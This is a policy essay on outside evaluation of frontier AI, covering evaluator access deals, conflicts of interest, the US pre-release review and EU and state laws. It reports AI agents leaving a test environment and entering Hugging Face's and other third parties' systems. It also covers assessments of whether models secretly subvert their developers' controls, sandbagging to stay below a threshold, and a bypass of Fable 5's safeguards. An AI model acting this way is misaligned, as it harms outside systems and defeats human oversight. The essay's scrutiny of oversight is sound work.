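SecureBio discloses which versions of a model it could use and for how long, who paid, and whether limited access affected its judgement of the risk. If it leaves something out of the public report, it says whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

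AEF-1 does not define acceptable risk, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much, so an evaluator could satisfy every item on the checklist and still have no limit to compare its results with. AEF-1 also describes the 20 days as only "often" necessary, so SecureBio could carry on with four days as long as it told readers, who then had to decide how far to discount the results.

The disclosure is still useful for accountability. If Astra turned out to have a dangerous ability that SecureBio had missed, investigators could see that OpenAI had controlled how much time SecureBio had. They could also ask SecureBio whether it had used the four days well and why it had agreed to do the work. One possible reason is that the companies "have all the bargaining power", as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR. If an evaluator refuses poor terms, the model may just get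 one fewer outside test.

### Anthropic's three tiers

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator that works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, so it does not have to fit all its work into the last few days before a release. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes METR's position as the highest of three tiers.

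| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, among others) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. The company compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. METR's researchers resemble those inspectors in having a desk and a laptop at the company, but they are there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank cannot choose or remove its inspectors.

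METR has strong publication rights on paper. Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

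Even a narrow redaction can remove a lot, because the facts that show how dangerous a model is may also be the ones a competitor most wants to know. Readers of METR's redacted November assessment can see its conclusion but cannot check most of METR's reasons for it, so they have to rely on METR's word.

METR also has its own secrecy rules. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers would show METR almost nothing without such rules, but the rules also prevent most of METR's own staff from checking the work.

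The first tier is more restrictive. SecureBio is using it to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Under SecureBio's principles, developers have no authority to redact results to hide unfavourable findings, but a company that can refuse publication altogether can hide them without redacting anything. Anthropic let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous report, and has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after this review.

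Requiring a company's approval to publish also limits what readers can learn from the reviews that do appear. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the two unfavourable ones. The public sees eight reviews, all favourable. Each may be honest and competent, but together they give a false picture.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November and linked them to its commitments under a White House accord on independent assessments. The table is based on the terms Mowshowitz quotes from the announcements.

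| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions | Four months; agreed models and approved staff only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet agreed |
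| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
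2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Like the claims in a safety case, these are much easier to assess than "the model is safe". The third depends heavily on the fourth. A search by Apollo that finds no attempts in the records of internal use is good evidence only if an attempt would have left a trace that Apollo could recognise. Readers of the final reports should look at the fourth claim before relying on the third.

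The claims contain no numbers, though, and the second does not define a "strong" test. There is also no stated consequence if a claim fails, so even if Apollo clearly finds that one is false, OpenAI would still have to decide what to do about it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports.

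Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that monitoring was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can look for a log that confirms this or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

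This rule has some merit, because engineers can be wrong about what happened in another team, and an inquiry could later hold OpenAI to a statement it has attested to. But a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to attest to something cannot tell whether it was a trade secret, a misunderstanding or a serious failure. The engineer also may not mention the weekend at all. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

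Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

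OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting small, since it was not legally obliged to admit anyone. The terms are also better in one respect than those of a pilot review in July and August. In that review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

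The bigger weakness is the choice of subjects. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results are used in decisions to release a model. That would bring an outsider much closer to the sufficiency judgement, but the outsider would still only observe how OpenAI makes it.

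### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, as PIP chose TÜV Rheinland. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable, even if it is unpaid.

In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. METR reports on its website that it is funded mainly by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies apart from free use of their models, and refuses donations from employees of frontier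 AI companies.

SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment, but it never accepts payment that depends on the results. Evaluators can rely on donors instead, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to sustain the field.

The consulting firm Accenture has a different kind of commercial tie to Anthropic. In mid-September Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although another part of Anthropic was already working with the firm to get businesses to adopt its AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. A month later Anthropic described its partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as one of several at an early stage, with more limited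 access than METR's. Even if Accenture did the evaluation for free, it could lose other business by offending Anthropic.

An open letter published on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would rule out such an arrangement if the other business is "significant". More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter has five conditions:

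- Evaluators should be independent of the companies, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations and let them report their disagreements.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report.
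- Their access should match that of highly privileged employees, apart from the data of customers and other third parties.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to the last of these, while OpenAI's agreement with Apollo falls well short of it. The letter, like AEF-1, covers the conditions of the work. A company could meet all five without ever stating how much risk it would accept.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's own members are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while people move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity with similar backers paid for the inspectors.

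A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), looks for gaps in AEF-1. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, but none about recent jobs or job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team for the November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the job discussions is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR had told its readers more than that question required.

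Goodfire is a more complicated case because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 and it now evaluates Anthropic's main rival. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over the firm. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

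Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. The test is sensible, but METR itself judges how the outsider would react.

A strict ban on ties could leave very few people to do the work. One estimate in NPR's report is that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before he turned to AI, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Toxicologists could make the same argument about the food ingredient panels. But the shortage of experts is a stronger reason to let those with ties measure the risk than to let them judge whether it is acceptable. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, suggests that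 universities, government agencies and civil society groups could also do some of the evaluating.

### Who decides that an incident is closed

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two people from METR and one from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

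The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Their report acknowledged that the agents were less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgement. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. These disclosures help readers judge how far to trust the findings. The investigators can answer for what they chose to read themselves and for how carefully they worded their conclusions, but not for everything in records that no human examined.

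On 28 July METR published a proposal for outside investigations of this kind, covering what questions they should answer, what access they might need and how investigators should share the findings. Agreeing on these points before an incident would at least spare investigators from negotiating them while the company is in trouble. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled that during his last week there, outside auditors were bargaining with the company over small improvements in access, after Altman had publicly promised employee-like access.

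Anthropic's models have also entered third parties' real systems, and the company searched its transcripts of what the models had done. A fourth incident came to light while material was being prepared for METR. The prospect of outside review may therefore have helped before METR had read anything, because someone had to go through the transcripts again.

The fourth incident also shows why a count of known incidents means little by itself. Suppose a search catches half of all incidents and finds three. The best estimate is then six in total, with three still undiscovered. If the search catches 80 percent, the estimate is fewer than four, so there may well be none left to find. Before calling the matter closed, a company needs to know what share of incidents its search catches. It could estimate this by planting artificial incidents in the records and counting how many the search finds.

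METR can publish its findings about incidents at Anthropic without the company's consent, but the announced terms do not let it keep an incident open. OpenAI's agreements do not give its evaluators that power either. At both companies, the risk owner decides when the cause is clear, when the search has gone far enough and whether the repair works. Under the American cybersecurity framework, an organisation should at least have criteria for declaring a recovery over.

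The repair is the easiest of these for an outsider to check, but outsiders do not always check it. For example, the outside reviewers of OpenAI's internal monitoring had not verified the fixes the company reported.

Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI has fired three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were fair, the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The open letter's protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who speak to them.

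After a developer closes its review of an incident, others can still pursue the matter. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, including people not on OpenAI's approved list.

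## US government testing before AI models are released

Since June 2026, federal agencies have been able to examine new AI models before release, whereas California's lawyers can question OpenAI only after something has gone wrong. Unlike METR and SecureBio, the federal government can also force a model off the market, and it did so ten days after President Trump ordered the new arrangement.

### The June executive order

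Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set a threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

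The departments had 60 days to design a voluntary framework to go with the threshold. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model before the public does. Their access comes after the government's, so the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days.

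Section 3 ends with a disclaimer. Nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

The threshold determines which models the government will examine, but the order contains no criterion for deciding whether an examined model is safe enough to release. The threshold also concerns only computer security, so a model could be very good at helping someone make a biological weapon and still not be covered.

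The order does not name the agency that tests a model during the 30 days. It also does not entitle the developer to a verdict or a list of things to fix, since agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". Until June, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was the main federal testing unit and published its findings about models' capabilities. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials then directed the center to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect.

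The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if big developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger.

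### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was a version of Claude Mythos 5, a model for selected organisations, with extra safeguards. If a request triggered these safeguards, Fable 5 passed it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, or left it unanswered, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) explained.

Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter". This is a notice under the export control rules that one company needs a licence for a particular product. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Because it could not reliably check its users' nationality,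 it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

The government cited national security but disclosed no specific threat. Most of what the public learned about its reasons came from the press. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts reports that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it do computer security tasks it was supposed to refuse. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

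Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same things and that defenders routinely needed these capabilities. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Their argument is good if the criterion was whether Fable 5 gave attackers something new, but irrelevant if it was whether Anthropic's safeguards worked as described. Lutnick may have had either criterion in mind, or another he could not discuss.

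Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that the Commerce Department let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The department lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved organisations in the United States.

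These promises are the closest thing to a public explanation of why Fable 5 could return. They mostly concern Anthropic's future conduct, but the reported worry was a flaw in a model already in use. Fox Business noted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. Another developer whose model had a similar flaw could not tell from the letter how much it would have to fix.

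In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government, and said publicly that it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his announcement with the words "Bad news". According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, OpenAI also said it did not think this kind of government access process should become "the long-term default".

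On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The public therefore knew that the government had asked for a delay and later dropped its objection, but not what had worried officials, what they had tested in those twelve days, or what result had reassured them. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

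A staged release can be sensible without any government involvement. Anthropic had chosen to limit an earlier Mythos model to selected partners, and OpenAI already ran a programme that gave trusted defenders early access to its models. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, sees it as a formal version of this industry practice that also gives the government early knowledge of what models can do. But a developer that stages a release on its own initiative can explain when the next stage begins. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had to wait for an answer from officials who had published no conditions.

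### A framework that only some companies can read

The administration finished the framework at the end of July and decided not to publish it. On 4 August officials went through it with a group of companies. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, from people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a risk to national security, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

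Officials refused to publish the review framework but said they would hold a public event to promote it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia are among the companies that can see the details, according to The Morning Dispatch. People in the industry told Semafor that other developers may be reluctant to volunteer for a review whose terms they cannot read.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking method, and quotes an unnamed White House official who said that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

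The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the government had declined to produce key documents in a letter of 30 October, despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter's accompanying index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full.

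| Records withheld | Pages | Date | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

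The government now says that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The national security exemption applies only to classified information, which appears to conflict with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. There was no sign of a later release by early December, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

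The index alone shows that the emails about trusted partners began five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving particular customers before they had finished writing the rules. When the group asked for the framework's legal authority, the only record the government identified was the draft executive order.

### Whether this is a licensing system

Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. He makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licence. But the government used export controls against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks later, and officials then approved OpenAI's broad launch. After that, Conner argues, no developer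 could regard the next request as optional. The journalist Timothy B. Lee used the same description in June, as did Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, in August.

According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the administration answers that the framework is voluntary and tries to balance American leadership in AI with security. The text of the order partly supports this. Section 3 authorises no licensing, but section 5 leaves every agency's existing powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order and the letter to Anthropic are therefore legally compatible, and if a developer declines the review, the government can still find another way to stop the model.

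The events of June are imperfect evidence about the framework because they predate it. The framework may have replaced improvised threats with a routine that companies prefer. Better evidence would be a case in which a developer declined the review, released a clearly covered model and suffered no consequences. No such case is publicly known, and the companies best placed to decline the review have little reason to do so.

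In some respects a developer has less protection than an applicant for an ordinary licence, who can usually read the requirements, get a decision and appeal against it. A voluntary review produces no formal refusal, so a developer could hardly rely on a ruling like *Hornsby v. Allen*. Export controls offer little more protection, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedures for judicial review of agency action, though a developer could still bring a constitutional claim.

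Without a criterion, officials also cannot dispel suspicions of favouritism. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in litigation when Lutnick sent his letter. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If officials had published a test beforehand and applied it to both Anthropic and OpenAI, they would have had a good answer to claims that the letter was retaliation.

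### What needs to stay secret

There are strong security reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer could train its model to do badly on published tasks to stay below the threshold. Some tasks may use unpatched software flaws or attack methods that the NSA wants to keep secret. A published list of trusted partners would show thieves where to look for a powerful model that they cannot get elsewhere. The government also says it compiled the partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists.

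These reasons apply much less to other parts of the arrangement.

| Information | Risk from publishing it | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and methods | High | Perhaps only that an independent group has checked them |
| Names of trusted partners | High before the public release | The names, some time afterwards |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Low | The kinds of organisation that qualify and the security they need |
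| Threshold for a covered model | Low if stated in general terms | A description of the capability |
| Reasons for restricting or clearing a model | Depends on the detail | A summary, after the developer has fixed any flaw |

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the benchmark classified while the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes criteria for trusted partners. Government-sponsored research centres with security clearance would assess the benchmark, and cleared agencies would still make the final decisions. An article in Tech Policy Press accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle, and argues for public standards by which people can judge the framework.

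A threshold can be made public without revealing the test. OpenAI, for example, has published its definition of a "Critical" cybersecurity model, and a hacker learns nothing useful from it. There is also a precedent for publishing some results, since the federal testing unit released public reports until officials paused them, though the newest models are more dangerous than the ones those reports covered.

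"State-of-the-art" is a general description, and two officials could easily disagree about which models it covers. A precise threshold would settle more cases, but it would also tell developers exactly how far to hold a model back to stay below it. Yet the framework already lets participating developers ask whether a model is covered, so only the companies with the most to gain from exploiting the threshold can learn which side of it their models fall on.

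### The September accord

In September Trump met the heads of leading AI companies and unveiled an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. NPR reported that the accord signalled no government regulation for now. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

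The published descriptions of the accord do not name a standard for the auditor to apply. A financial auditor, by comparison, checks a company's accounts against accounting standards that the company did not write.

On 3 December administration officials met the six companies and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's summary:

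- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies will have "minimum internal standards" for these controls, and will aim to have had an independent committee of the board review compliance with the accord.

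The auditors could therefore be working a month before the standards exist. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. This may be a reasonable start, since nobody has much experience of auditing AI developers, and a written standard would at least give the auditor something to check. But confirming that a company followed its own standard does not show that the standard was good enough, just as TÜV Rheinland could approve PIP's quality system while the factory used industrial silicone.

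The auditor's role is also unclear, because assessing safety practices means checking the company's conduct, while monitoring model safety sounds more like measuring how its models behave. An auditor hired to assess practices may later have to explain why it did not monitor the models. Neither account mentions a penalty for a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor.

### Who would answer for harm

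Suppose federal agencies examine a covered model for 30 days and raise no objection. The developer releases it, criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die as a result.

The developer would be the obvious defendant. It is the risk owner, it formally makes the decision to release the model, and the order gives it no immunity. Its lawyers would cite the government's review as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. The review could impress a jury, but its value as evidence would depend on what the agencies tested and what they told the developer. If they had warned of exactly this kind of attack, the review would help the families instead. But the warning might be classified, and the government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would expose state secrets, which could leave the families unable to prove a strong case.

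Suing the government would be harder. The order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. People can sue federal agencies for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but that law exempts decisions that involve discretion and policy judgement, even bad ones.

The Supreme Court explained the limits of that exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), after a baby caught polio from an oral vaccine. The family said that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the regulations required. The court let the case go ahead because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific mandatory rule. If a published pass mark bound the NSA, a lawsuit claiming that the agency had ignored it could go ahead for the same reason. Without one, almost anything the agency decided about a model would count as discretion, so the lack of a pass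 mark would protect the government even more than it protects a private evaluator.

Congress could still hold the agencies to account. Its committees can hear classified evidence, and several senators have already written to the administration with questions about the framework. The committees could find out which tests the NSA ran and whether it ran them competently. But the NSA could say that its job was to measure the model's abilities, the White House could say that a voluntary framework involves no approval, and the developer could say that it had given the government 30 days to object.

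With GPT-5.6, OpenAI could not easily use that last defence and claim later that officials had made up its mind. It had wanted an open launch on 26 June, before it had the government's agreement, so it had evidently judged for itself that the model was safe enough. A developer that waited for the government's view before forming its own could make that claim more believably, and it might be true that nobody had made the sufficiency judgement for its model.

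The government can also err by blocking a model that should be available. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 to find weaknesses in its network would have lost that help for nineteen days in June. Lutnick signed the letter, so it is clear who made the decision. But if the hospital's network was breached during those days, it would struggle to win compensation from the government. It would have to get past the exception for discretionary decisions, and it would have no published limit to support an argument that Fable 5 should have stayed available.

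## Laws and codes that call for outside assessment of AI

The laws on advanced AI passed by the European Union and several American states are public, unlike the federal framework. Most of these laws mention outside assessors, but only the Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire one every year. None sets a limit on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

| Instrument | Is outside assessment required? | Who picks the assessor? | What does the assessor judge? | By what criterion? | Who stays responsible? |
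|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes for companies that sign, with two exceptions | Developer | The model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards | Developer sets its own limits for acceptable risk | Developer |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Only for some systems | Usually the developer | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Technical standards, where they exist | Developer |
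| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No, only disclosure of any that took place | Developer | Whatever the developer asks about | None in the law | Developer |
| California's SB 813 | No | Developer | The risks of a system or model | The assessor's own methods, which it submits to the state | Developer, with the audit as evidence in court |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yes, every year from 2028 | Developer | Whether the developer obeyed the Act and its own framework | The Act and the framework | Developer |

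### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it does not require an outside evaluator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

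The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders test each model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

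The promise has two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks the developer has no reason to think unacceptable. It can also skip them if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This allowance works like a guard band, but nobody has said how wide it should be. The second exception could matter a lot, because a developer that offers poor terms may find no evaluator willing to do the job.

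The Code lets the developer judge what is sufficient, but requires it to set a criterion. For each systemic risk, the developer normally has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain why its use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, add a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable by its own criteria. These requirements go further than those in any American law.

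Two companies could still set their limits at very different levels. An outside evaluator can report that a model is below the developer's limit, but the Code does not call for it to judge whether that limit is set at the right level. That judgement falls to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office receives the developer's framework and its report on each model, including any reports from outside evaluators or the reasons why there are none. It can also appoint independent experts to test a model, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The public may see much less, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

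The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a medical device. Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance. Notified bodies, the kind of organisation that approved PIP's quality system, assess some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and the AI in some products that already needed their approval.

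Under the EU AI Act, a developer of a biometric system can usually do without a notified body, an outside assessor, if it fully applies the EU's official technical standards, but it needs one if those standards do not exist. The notified body would then have to work without detailed criteria, relying on the Act's general wording, which requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" and does not specify a level. The European standards organisations missed their 2025 deadline for the standards, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly for that reason.

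### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* calls it the first AI safety legislation of its kind in the country. The act requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could apparently comply by disclosing that.

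The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Developers have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can later use the evidence to write better rules. This is sensible when nobody knows where a limit should be, but developers set the limits until those rules are written. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the law a step forward but wanted stronger minimum risk thresholds and technically robust outside evaluations.

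According to Legal Dive, SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required annual third-party audits from 2026. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two milder laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

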